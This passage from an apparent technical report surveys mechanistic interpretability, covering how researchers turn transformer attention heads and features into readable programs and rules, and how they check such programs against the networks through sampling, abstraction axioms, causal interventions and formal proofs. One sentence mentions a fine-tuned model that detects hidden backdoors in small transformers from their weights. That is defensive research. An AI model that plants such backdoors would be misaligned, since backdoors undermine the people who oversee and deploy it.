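The last column of the table is more worrying, because for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Only six heads in GPT-2, and one of the 704 in TinyLlama, were best described by the program written for them. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. But it also means that a program written from a head's data usually describes that head poorly, and that the good matches come from a small set of generic patterns.

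This also affects their finding that larger models are easier to describe. They suggest this is because heads become more specialised as models grow. A simpler explanation is that the programs for larger models were chosen from larger libraries, of about 700 programs instead of 144.

### Running the model with the programs inside

Similar attention patterns don't guarantee similar behaviour, so Hayes and colleagues also inserted the programs into the models. Each replaced head used its program's output instead of computing its own attention matrix. They started with the heads that had the highest IoU.

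They measured the damage with perplexity, the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by only 16%, equivalent to the average probability falling from 0.25 to about 0.22. Replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads with a simple positional pattern raised its perplexity by more than 1,000%. IoU was a good guide to the damage, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in every model.

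The perplexity test used the same kind of simple stories that Claude had worked from when writing the programs. Hayes and colleagues also ran a harder test on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science and common sense, and found no significant loss of accuracy with up to 30–40% of heads replaced. But each benchmark had only 200 questions, so chance could hide a drop of several points.

The first programs substituted for attention heads were also the easiest ones. Many heads in GPT-2 are what interpretability researchers call attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute must still attend to something, often the first token. A one-line program describes a sink well, but the head may barely matter to the model's output. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many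 high-scoring programs are not very complex, and that the small gains in accuracy in some models may be "akin to a pruning effect".

As a baseline, Hayes and colleagues gave each replaced head a random program of the wrong type. With a quarter of its heads replaced this way, Llama-3B scored 27.7% on HellaSwag and 25.7% on ARC-Easy, where guessing gets about 25%. The choice of program therefore matters a great deal, but this baseline is easy to beat because a wrong program makes a head collect information from the wrong places, which can do more harm than removing the head.

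Even a perfect program of this kind would predict only where a head attends. The model would still use the learned matrices `W_V` and `W_O` to determine what the head copies from there. The program also works from the text, while the head works from activations computed by earlier layers. A program might therefore match the head's attention by finding a verb's subject with an English parser, which may itself be a trained model, without showing how the network finds the subject.

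### Rules for what a head writes

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes the information that an attention head moves. It starts from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to write an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers use these directions as candidate features.

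Suppose `d_q` and `d_k` are the directions of two features in a head's input, and `u` is the direction of a feature in its output. Two numbers then describe how they interact:

```
attn-score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k
value-score(k)   = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u
```

The attention score is the same kind of product as a D-RASP selector, with features in place of tokens. It is high if a position with feature `q` attends strongly to a position with feature `k`. The value score is high if attending to `k` activates the output feature. When both scores are high, Friedman and colleagues write a skip-gram rule, such as "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English". When the attention score is high but the value score is negative, they write an absence rule, such as one in which "Montreal ... speaks" makes "English" less likely.

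A third kind of rule comes from competition between the other two. If "Vancouver" and "Montreal" received equal attention and had value scores of 1 and -1, the feature would be active only in texts that mention Vancouver more often than Montreal. Friedman and colleagues call rules of this kind counting rules and found a few examples in GPT-2 small.

For each output feature, they considered 10,000 pairs of input features and ranked them, either by the scores or by how much each pair affected the feature on some training data. They then tested whether the top rules could predict when the feature is active, using 100 features from each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. About 100 skip-gram rules each were enough to describe a majority of the features well, and some needed fewer. One feature in the first layer mostly follows the single rule "If ... then".

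This test is easier than it sounds because, for each feature, the rules only have to separate the texts that activate it most strongly from texts that don't activate it at all. The rules also fit less well in higher layers. In the first layer, input features correspond to tokens, so a rule refers to actual words. In higher layers, a rule refers to features that need their own descriptions, and Friedman and colleagues have no rules for the MLPs in between.

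Absence rules seem to be common. Friedman and colleagues' estimates range from over a quarter of features in the first layer to a majority of all features with a skip-gram rule. People who interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it will tend to miss these rules, because the relevant texts are those where the feature stays inactive.

Other researchers have tried to make descriptions of features more formal without using the weights at all. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a small pattern language with three basic elements: an exact string, all forms of a word, and all words in a category. For example, this pattern matches "green or yellow":

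```
[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]
```

The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote such patterns for features of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B and also evaluated how well they matched. The patterns were about as accurate as plain English descriptions. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two standard methods that use English.

The pattern language has a precise grammar, but only the language model's judgement determines which words belong to `[:field color:]`, so a solver can't reason about such a pattern. A pattern also describes only when a feature is active, not how the network computes the feature or what the feature causes.

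### Language models as readers of weights

The methods so far either show a language model examples of a network's activity or start from features that another method has found. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his collaborators took a more direct approach by giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as plain text and asking what the networks did. Kundu (2026) reports in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that it named the correct video game for all four game-playing networks it was given. It was also given the middle layers of three small language models that predict text one character at a time, and it correctly identified each model's training language and the attention heads that copy earlier characters.

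Kundu repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks, using more attempts and fixing the grading rules in advance. Claude named three of four Atari games, succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts, and recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. All four game networks had the same number of inputs and outputs, so Claude could not identify a game from its network's shape.

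The results on the small language models are the most relevant to program extraction. In all 15 runs, Claude's list of heads included the one that measurably did the copying. But it answered every time that the training text was English, although only one of the three models had learned English. The other two had learned Python code and Japanese in Latin letters. Claude could find a known mechanism in the weights, but guessed what kind of text the model had learned. Similarly, in 47 of 56 runs on simple control tasks, it named the standard benchmark with the same number of inputs and outputs as the network.

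*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) finds a similar pattern with small image classifiers. Claude Opus 5.5 did local arithmetic on the weights accurately and recovered some real structure. But 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs already suggest a classifier for the CIFAR-10 dataset, so a correct answer about what the network does may come from its shape alone.

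Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports that Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved in the original study, thinks the models probably have this ability only because they learned from earlier experiments by humans. This fits Kundu's results, since the copying heads and controllers that Claude recognised or wrote are all well documented. An algorithm that nobody has described would be a harder test.

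In Takehi and colleagues' best-known result, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised its score on a maths benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and the edit mostly stopped this. In Kundu's work, Claude reached 51–58% by changing a different part of the network, the final layer normalisation and the scores of two output tokens. The similar results from two quite different edits suggest that a repair can succeed without an explanation of how the model does maths.

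Language models still struggle with larger networks. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested them on 42 tasks with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers without running them, but couldn't yet repair language models or tell impossible edits from hard ones.

*Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes Weight Oracles, for which researchers fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to diagnose properties of small transformers, such as hidden backdoors, from their weights. Ordinary code does the arithmetic that doesn't require learning.

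Explaining what part of a network does is not the same as replacing it with code, and explanations are hard to grade when nobody understands the network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) avoids the grading problem with a benchmark of 84 small transformers built from known RASP programs. An agent receives the relevant parts of a network and has to explain the role of each. The program's source code supplies the correct answers, which are not available for pretrained language models.

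### How much of a language model is code so far

MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in the layers of a transformer like GPT-2, and attention heads hold most of the rest. Hayes and colleagues' programs replace only the heads' query and key matrices, which hold about a sixth of the weights. Replacing these matrices in a quarter of the heads therefore covers about 4% of the weights, and replacing them in 40% of the heads covers about 7%. The proportions are somewhat different in Llama models, and the number of weights is a crude measure of computation. The share of useful computation replaced is probably smaller, because many of the replaced heads are attention sinks.

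Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model has a simple program, because its training data are so varied, including grammar and knowledge about the world. Knowledge is the clearest example, since a program that gives the capital of every country has to contain the list, however well its author understands the rest of the network. A program containing all of a model's knowledge could therefore be far too long to read, even if each part were clear.

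Huang and colleagues expect language models to contain short programs for individual tasks, though they haven't yet tried to extract one. Their main evidence is that induction heads, the mechanism in the extracted string-copying program, also occur in real language models. Such programs would improve on circuits, the usual output of interpretability research. A circuit is the part of a network that matters for some behaviour, and it tends to be tied to one sentence template and one input length. For copying, a circuit would have to link the prediction to every earlier position, because the matching token could be at any of them, while a program needs only one selection rule for all lengths.

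## How is an extracted program checked against its network?

Most researchers check an extracted program by estimating its match accuracy from a sample. If the program and the network agree on all `n` randomly drawn inputs, then with 95% confidence they disagree on fewer than about `3/n` of all inputs from the same source. For 10,000 agreements, that is 0.03%. The estimate doesn't apply to inputs from another source, such as longer strings, and a sample can easily miss a rare disagreement.

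In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied a transformer that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A short program matched the transformer on every example in the dataset used to select the program. Somani then trained a small ReLU network to imitate the transformer's choices and used an SMT solver to check whether the program and the imitation could differ within a limited set of inputs. The solver found that they differed on an input consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program chose a double quotation mark, as a person would, while the imitation and the transformer both chose a single one.

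Even perfect match accuracy would not show how the network gets from input to output, because quite different programs can solve the same task, as Sun and Toneva's six programs do. The inner steps matter to anyone who wants to edit the network or predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs.

### Maps between activations and program values

Palumbo and colleagues proposed a test that covers the inner steps. They treat both the network and its explanation as programs, with the explanation written in a second language that people can read. They split each into the same number of components. After component `i`, the abstraction map `α_i` turns the network's activations into the explanation's value. The concretisation map `γ_i` turns a value in the explanation into activations that can represent it.

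Both kinds of map come from abstract interpretation, a method from the 1970s for approximating what a program can do. When this method is used to verify networks with interval bounds, `γ` returns a set of values, so the results hold for every input. Palumbo and colleagues' `γ` returns a single vector, which is easy to insert into a running network, but the test then does not cover every input.

For the parity network from the first section, `α` sends (0,0) to "even", and both (0,1) and (1,0) to "odd". `γ` can send "even" to (0,0) and "odd" to either (1,0) or (0,1). Each component reads one bit.

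The test has four axioms. In the formulas below, `t(x)` is the network's output, `T_i(x)` is its activations after `i` components, and `R_i` is the rest of the network after component `i`. `h_i` is the program's `i`th component, and `H_i` is the program's first `i` components together.

```
prefix equivalence:        α_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(α_0(x))
component equivalence:     α_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(α_(i-1)(T_(i-1)(x)))
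prefix replaceability:     t(x) = R_i(γ_i(H_i(α_0(x))))
component replaceability:  t(x) = R_i(γ_i(h_i(α_(i-1)(T_(i-1)(x)))))
```

Each equation must hold at every component with probability at least `1 - ε` for an input drawn from a chosen distribution. A smaller `ε` means a better explanation. The table checks the second component of the parity network on the input 0, 1, 1, for which the hidden state takes the values (0,0), (0,1) and (0,0) in turn.

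| Axiom | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's state (0,1) means "odd". The program has also reached "odd" after reading 0 and 1. |
| Component equivalence | The network's earlier state (0,0) means "even". One program step on the bit 1 gives "odd", which matches (0,1). |
| Prefix replaceability | The program's "odd" becomes (1,0). The network reads the last 1 from there and ends in (0,0), as it normally does. |
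| Component replaceability | The network reads the 0, the program reads the first 1, and the network reads the last 1 from (1,0). It again ends in (0,0). |

Under both replaceability axioms, the network continues from (1,0) instead of (0,1), the state it would otherwise have been in. The result is the same because the network treats the two states alike.

Match accuracy is prefix equivalence for the last component only. Hayes and colleagues tested a version of component replaceability when they inserted Python programs into language models, but they measured perplexity instead of exact agreement.

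### Two networks tested with the axioms

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT. The network takes a logical formula such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)" and predicts whether any choice of true and false values satisfies it. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, which gives at most 32 possible choices. The network was 99.76% accurate.

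They concluded that the first layer collects the two parts of each clause. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular choices satisfy, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. The extracted program has three corresponding steps. These are its error rates, each the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

| Program step | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
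|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evaluate the choices | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Combine the results | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

For the middle step, the program uses small decision trees, which can express conditions such as "this choice satisfies the formula and that one doesn't". Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler version, in which each neuron is active if any choice on its list satisfies the formula. The simpler version was wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons on 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the decision trees. But its final answer differed from the network's on only 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3%. Comparing only the final answers would therefore favor the program that describes the neurons less accurately.

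The error rates also depend on the analyst's choices. The error for reading clauses is 0.004% if "a or b" and "b or a" count as the same clause, but 85% if the order has to match. Ignoring the order is reasonable, since it makes no logical difference. It is harder to justify setting active neurons to 2 in the concretisation map when the abstraction map treats any neuron above 0.5 as active. Without this amplification, the replaceability error of the middle step rises from 1.3% to 25%. In the real network, several moderately active neurons often add up to an answer, whereas in the program one active neuron is enough.

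Their other example is a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which Nanda and colleagues had explained in 2023. The network represents `a` and `b` by sines and cosines at five frequencies `w`, combines these into the sine and cosine of `w(a + b)`, and chooses the number `c` that maximizes the sum of the five values `cos(w(a + b - c))`. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when `c` is the correct answer.

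The program matched the network perfectly on the test data, which gives an `ε` of 0.03%. The program's inner values are real numbers, so Palumbo and colleagues had to decide when to count two values as equal. For the combined sines and cosines, they counted two sets of values as equal if both led to the same results in the network and the program. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the program and the network never agreed, and `ε` was 1. They acknowledge that defining equality by later results makes the equivalence axioms a weaker check on the inner steps. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so running all of them would show for certain how often the outputs match, with no need for an estimate.

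### How errors add up

A program can pass component equivalence at every step and still fail as a whole. After `i + 1` components, it can be wrong only if it was already wrong after `i` components or if the next one introduces an error. So:

```
P(wrong after i + 1 components)  ≤  P(wrong after i components) + ε
```

By the union bound, the error after `i` components is therefore at most `i · ε`. If each component is wrong on 1% of inputs, the bound guarantees at least 90% agreement after ten components but guarantees nothing after a hundred. If the errors were independent, agreement after a hundred components would be about 37%.

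GPT-3 has 96 layers, or 192 components if each layer's attention heads count as one and its MLP as another. A program that describes all of them would need an error of about 0.005% or less on each component to guarantee 99% agreement with the network. Showing this by sampling would take nearly 60,000 inputs per component with no errors.

Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar bound for the replaceability axioms only by assuming that every layer is invertible and that `γ` exactly undoes `α`. Most real layers are not invertible, so the axioms for whole prefixes need their own measurements.

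The bound is a worst case, and actual errors can be much smaller. Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses in the first step of their 2-SAT program with random ones. Since each formula has ten clauses, this made about 9.5% of the clause lists wrong. The component axiom errors for the later steps didn't change, because those axioms test each step on the network's own activations. The prefix equivalence error for the final answer rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%, since a wrong clause often doesn't affect whether a formula is satisfiable.

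### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks from 2021 onwards, tests an explanation by intervening on the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes `S = a + b` and then adds `c`. A researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, and copies the activations that supposedly hold `S` from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the sum of either input. If the network instead adds `b` and `c` first, nothing in it holds `a + b`, and the swap will usually produce a different output.

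Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. Because the copied activations come from a real run, researchers don't need a concretisation map. Palumbo and colleagues object that the measure compares only outputs and doesn't directly check whether the inner values match.

For example, a network might store `1/x` where the algorithm stores a positive number `x`. Copying `1/x` from another run has the same effect as copying `x` in the algorithm, so the accuracy is 100%. Prefix equivalence detects the difference if the abstraction map has to be linear, because no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve `1/x`. If the map can be any function, it can invert the number, and the test no longer detects the difference. The verdict therefore depends on which maps are allowed, which can make the test almost meaningless,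 although `1/x` is arguably just another way of storing `x`.

### When the abstraction map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the map from activations to the algorithm's values can be arbitrarily complicated. The main assumption is that different inputs lead to different activations, and there is also a condition on the outputs. Roughly, the activations then determine the input, so a complicated enough map can work out the input and compute whatever value the algorithm needs, even if the network never computes it.

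Their experiments show that this happens in practice. In one task, models complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on this task, and so did the smallest trained models in one family, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map therefore carries information about the network, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

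Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known exception in a pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly nonlinear representations. Sutter and colleagues cite several papers as strong evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly, so a linear test might reject a correct explanation.

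For most programs in this report, the maps are too simple to perform the network's computation themselves. MIPS, for instance, turns a hidden value into a whole number with one subtraction and one division. The concern is greater for methods that train a large model to find the map.

Several explanations can pass even when the rules are fixed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) separates an explanation into an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. In tests on networks small enough to list every candidate, the paper found incompatible explanations that met the same criteria at every stage of the analysis. One response it discusses is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network's behaviour, without claiming that it is the only correct one. That may be enough for repairing a network, but it gives up the aim of recovering the program the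 network runs.

### Proofs instead of samples

A proof can cover every input, and understanding the network can make the proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 transformers with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

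All the networks work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one lower, then copies what it attends to. A 40 therefore gets over 200,000 times as much weight as a 30.

Each proof has two parts. One is a procedure that calculates a lower bound on the accuracy from the weights. The other is a mathematical argument that this bound is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Most of the proof's length is the record of running the procedure, so Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of arithmetic operations. They compared 102 proof strategies, including these:

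| Strategy | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Treat groups of similar inputs together | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The 95.3% proof relies on the network mixing the numbers it attends to. For the input 5, 40, 12, 30, it is enough to check inputs made up of 40, 30 and one other number, such as 5, 40, 5, 30 and 12, 40, 12, 30. If the network is right on all of them, it is also right on the mixture. This takes about four million times less computation than running every input.

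The 70.2% proof also uses the fact that the head barely attends to numbers far below the largest. It groups all such cases together and counts them all as wrong if the network might fail on the worst one.

The fourth strategy is weaker because of how it adds bounds. Suppose that the worst case of `f(x,y) + g(y,z)` is too expensive to compute directly. Adding the minimum of `f` to the minimum of `g` gives a valid bound, but the two minima may need different values of `y`, which can't occur together. If `g` depends mostly on `y`, the proof can move its average over `z` into the first term:

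```
min (f(x,y) + mean_z g(y,z))  +  min (g(y,z) - mean_z g(y,z))
```

The second term is now close to zero, so little is lost. This method doubles the proven accuracy for about the same amount of computation, but choosing it requires knowing which parts of the network depend on what.

The bounds can also help grade an explanation. If the explanation is right, a number's attention score depends only on its size, so the matrix of scores is rank one (the product of a column and a row). The closer a network's matrix was to rank one, the better the bounds tended to be for proofs of the same length, although the correlation was moderate.

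*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used such bounds to compare its explanation of these networks with those of two earlier papers, which had proposed different algorithms. It converted all three explanations into proofs, and its own gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended rigorous explanation to the MLP of a modular addition network, which earlier work had left unexplained, and supported the explanation with a formal proof.

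The bound applies to the network's accuracy, so even a useful bound does not show that the explanation is right. A wrong explanation still produces a valid but poor bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method works for any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is again the accumulation of errors. A proof has to assume that the small unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way. Ten random errors of size 0.1 typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof must allow for 1. Gross and colleagues replaced each of the matrices behind the attention scores with a rank-one approximation, and the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel,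 and suggest that we may have to settle for estimates of the typical case.

### Bounds for parts of language models

For language models, the nearest equivalent is to bound the difference between one part of the model and its readable replacement. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for sparse autoencoders and for transcoders, which imitate an MLP using a small number of active features. They connected the MLP and the transcoder to the same input, subtracted their outputs, and used a neural network verifier to bound the difference. The bound holds for every activation in a region, which they built by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms.

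In GPT-2, the proven gap grew in later layers. Loose bounds can't fully explain this, because the largest gaps found by adversarial search grew too. Ladner and Althoff say the later layers' features are arguably too unfaithful to interpret. Training one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders with the verifier in mind cut the proven gap by about 90%. The verifiers can't yet track a region of inputs through the whole model, so each layer is checked on its own region, built from sampled activations.

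People usually read the 20 most active features. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the overlap between the two top-20 sets (shared features divided by all features in either set) was 0.27 in GPT-2's least stable layer, which means they shared roughly 8 or 9 features out of 20. The sparse autoencoder isn't necessarily to blame, because such a change also altered GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

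Somani's check was closer to those used for lifters, but it required rebuilding part of the model first. Somani searched a model the size of GPT-2 for a small group of components that chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. One candidate got all 256 prompts used to select it right, but only 247 of 256 new ones. A later candidate got 255 of 256. The first candidate to pass on new prompts contained all 144 attention heads.

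For the quotation-mark task, Somani removed layer normalisation, replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs, and adjusted only the weights into and out of those programs. The final circuit consists of the embedding, the first MLP and one program head. A solver confirmed that the circuit makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that changing each entry of its final vector by up to 0.01 cannot alter that choice. Somani notes that running the circuit would have been enough to check the list, but it could not have covered the infinitely many changes to the vector. The proof applies only to the modified model, and there is a known counterexample outside the list.

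*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers on image classifiers, to find circuits that provably agree with the network throughout a continuous region of inputs.

### What lifters have and networks lack

Most checks on lifters have some counterpart for networks:

| For a lifter | For a program extracted from a network |
|---|---|
| Run the machine code and its translation on the same inputs | Match accuracy |
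| Use a solver to find inputs on which two lifters disagree | Compare rival explanations, for example by the bounds they give |
| Prove each instruction's translation correct for every machine state | Component equivalence, from samples or proved for a small region |
| Combine checked translations into a proof about a whole function | Prefix equivalence, measured separately |
| Look up the correct result in the processor's manual | None for learned components |

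The most important difference in the third row is that most of McSema's templates are provably exact, while the pieces extracted from a network have a small error. A hundred exact steps in sequence are still exact. The proofs also hold in every program, whereas a check on a neuron or an attention head applies to one network.

An extracted program can be proved exactly equivalent to its network when the translation involves no interpretation, as in Huang and colleagues' first D-RASP version of a transformer with linear layer normalisation. A template-based lifter translates machine code in much the same way. The proof no longer applies once Huang and colleagues shorten the program to make it readable.

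Networks also have no counterpart to the manual used to settle disagreements between lifters. When two explanations of a neuron disagree, researchers can run more experiments on the network, but nobody specified what the neuron was supposed to compute. The analyst also chooses the abstraction map, so the map is part of the explanation that needs checking. For machine code, the manual defines which bits make up `eax`, so a computation can't be hidden in the way a lifter reads a register.

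## Is the deeper gap the missing semantics or the unknown primitives?

One could argue that a complete and correct list of a language model's features, each with a name such as "Canadian city" or "inside a quotation", would bring researchers no closer to an IR. The list would not specify how a feature affects later layers or what happens when two features are active together. A processor manual that named `add`, `cmp` and `jb` without giving their effects would be just as useless for writing a lifter. If this argument is right, the missing semantics is the deeper gap.

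Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a small language model into simple parts and drew attribution graphs, in which an arrow shows how strongly one part influenced another on a particular text. They point out that such a graph does not represent "the functional relationship between upstream and downstream nodes", so nobody could use it to compute the model's output without the model.

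Two small neurons show the problem. Let `p` and `q` be features that are either 0 or 1:

```
n1 = ReLU(p + q - 1)
n2 = ReLU(p + q)
```

The neuron `n1` computes "p and q", while `n2` counts how many of the two features are active. When both features are 1, a small change in either one changes `n1` and `n2` by the same amount, so a graph based on gradients has identical arrows for the two neurons. But when only `p` is 1, `n1` is 0 and `n2` is 1.

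Bushnaq and colleagues treat finding the missing rules as unfinished work and don't claim it is impossible. Boggust and colleagues make a milder complaint, that natural language is too imprecise to describe the computational roles of features. The strong claim goes further than either because it separates names from rules, so researchers could have every name without having a single rule.

### Cases with names, rules or both

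Earlier sections contain several cases that test the claim:

| Case | Are the parts known? | Do they have exact rules? | Can people read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trained network | Only the operators | Yes | No |
| D-RASP program with 16 million lines | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Features with English labels | Roughly | No | Only as a list of names |
| Transformer that Tracr compiled from a program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
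| Lifted binary without variable names | Yes | Yes | The steps, but not their purpose |

Knowing the semantics of the operators isn't enough to understand a network from its raw weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about neurons. A description of what every neuron does to its inputs is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and most of its terms refer to neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

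The D-RASP program, the unshortened translation of the four-layer model for finding the most frequent character, is more revealing. Every line has an exact meaning, except for the approximation of layer normalisation. Many of the variables are readable too, because a variable that has not passed through an MLP holds shares of tokens or positions. But the program has 16,201,616 lines, which would take 188 days to read at one line per second.

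Huang and colleagues made the program readable by cutting it to three lines. This identified the few operations that mattered without changing the language's definitions, but the shorter program was no longer exact.

The choice of variables also matters. Huang and colleagues note that earlier translations of transformers into formal logic usually produce one formula for each dimension of the residual stream. These formulas are exact, but a single dimension generally has no meaning a person would recognise, and a wider network needs more formulas. The length of a D-RASP program doesn't depend on the network's width.

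Transformers compiled by Tracr are readable because a programmer chose the variables and rules before the weights existed. They show that knowing the variable names and rules is enough to understand a transformer when its program is short. A Tracr transformer compiled from a program with millions of lines would be no easier to read than the program.

A lifted binary without variable names is the most awkward case for the strong claim, because it shows that an IR needs an exact rule for every operation but doesn't need to explain what its variables are for. By this standard, the graph of operators, with definitions such as TorchLean's, is already an IR for networks. The strong claim is therefore false if it refers to an IR in the ordinary sense, but more plausible if it refers to something closer to source code, with variables and steps that a person could follow.

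### Names without rules

A language model writes most feature labels after seeing some of the texts on which the feature is most active. One common method shows it five texts and another shows it 20. This procedure can fail even when the goal is only to name the feature. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a certain neuron, but with a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

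A correct label can also leave most questions about a feature unanswered. From the label "Canadian city", a reader can't tell how active the feature is on "Quebec", which is both a city and a province, or on "London, Ontario". The label also doesn't describe how the feature affects the next token.

Boggust and colleagues designed semantic regexes, the pattern language described earlier, to remove some of this vagueness. They examined thousands of features by hand and added a construct whenever a recurring pattern called for one, until the language could describe every feature they looked at. Besides its three basic elements, the language can restrict a pattern to a context and mark part of it as optional:

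```
@{:context politics:}([:field color:])
[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]
```

The first pattern matches "Green" in "Green Party" but not "green" in "green apple". The second matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

Such a pattern makes a more specific claim than a sentence does. For one feature, the English description mentioned years, times and numeric references associated with events, and the pattern was `[:symbol 54:]`. If the feature is inactive on "54 apples", the pattern is wrong, while the English description would be hard to refute.

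Only one of the tests that Boggust and colleagues used, called faithfulness, concerns what a feature causes. It compares the model's output when researchers amplify the feature with its output when they remove it, and checks whether the description fits the difference. Other tests check whether texts written to fit the description activate the feature, or whether the description fits texts that are known to activate it. Boggust and colleagues list statistically significant results for the tests of when a feature is active, but none for faithfulness. A semantic regex is thus a more formal name for a feature. Like the condition of an `if` statement, it describes when the feature is active, but not what the feature then does.

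### What a rule for a learned component needs

A labeled feature lacks three things that an instruction has: a fixed abstraction map, a rule in terms of the mapped variables, and independence of that rule from context.

The axioms in the previous section can test the map and the rule of a learned component, though only on a sample of inputs. They don't test whether the rule is readable, which Palumbo and colleagues consider subjective and domain-specific, and therefore hard to formalise.

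The parity network from the first section shows how much of a rule follows from good labels. The labels "odd so far, new bit 0" for `a` and "even so far, new bit 1" for `b` determine the neurons' values for every input. Anyone who has these labels can work out that the count is odd if exactly one of the neurons is active.

However, the labels also fit the rule "the count is odd if `a` or `b` is active, or both". No input ever makes both neurons active, so the two rules agree on every input. They disagree about what would happen if somebody set both neurons to 1. When the next bit is 1, the "or both" rule predicts that the network will end up in an even state, and the other predicts an odd one. The formulas settle the question:

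```
a = ReLU(1 + 1 - 1) = 1
b = ReLU(1 - 1 - 1) = 0
```

The state (1,0) means "odd", so "exactly one" is the right rule.

This is a serious problem for the strong claim. If the labels are exact definitions, they already describe the network's behaviour on every input. They don't describe its behaviour in states that no input produces, which matters to anyone who wants to edit the network. Researchers can work out that behaviour from the weights if they know which activations represent each feature as well as its name. Friedman and colleagues' attention scores are an example.

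### How context gets into the rules

Every rule in the parity network involves two neurons and one bit, whereas softmax, layer normalisation and MLPs in a transformer can make the effect of one feature depend on everything else that is active.

Suppose an attention head gives the token "Montreal" a score of 2 and every other token a score of 0. With one other token in the text, "Montreal" gets 88% of the attention. With ten others, it gets 42%. If there is one other token with a score of 4, "Montreal" gets 12%. The amount of information the head moves from "Montreal" therefore depends on the other tokens, even though its rule for scoring "Montreal" is the same in all three cases.

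Part of this rule does hold in every context. "Montreal" always gets about 7.4 times as much attention as a token with a score of 0, because the ratio of two softmax weights depends only on the difference between their scores. We can therefore write an exact rule for the scores, and context affects the result only when softmax combines them. Likewise, a D-RASP program can use a selector's scores only inside `aggregate`, so the smallest attention operation that produces a value for later steps is a whole aggregation.

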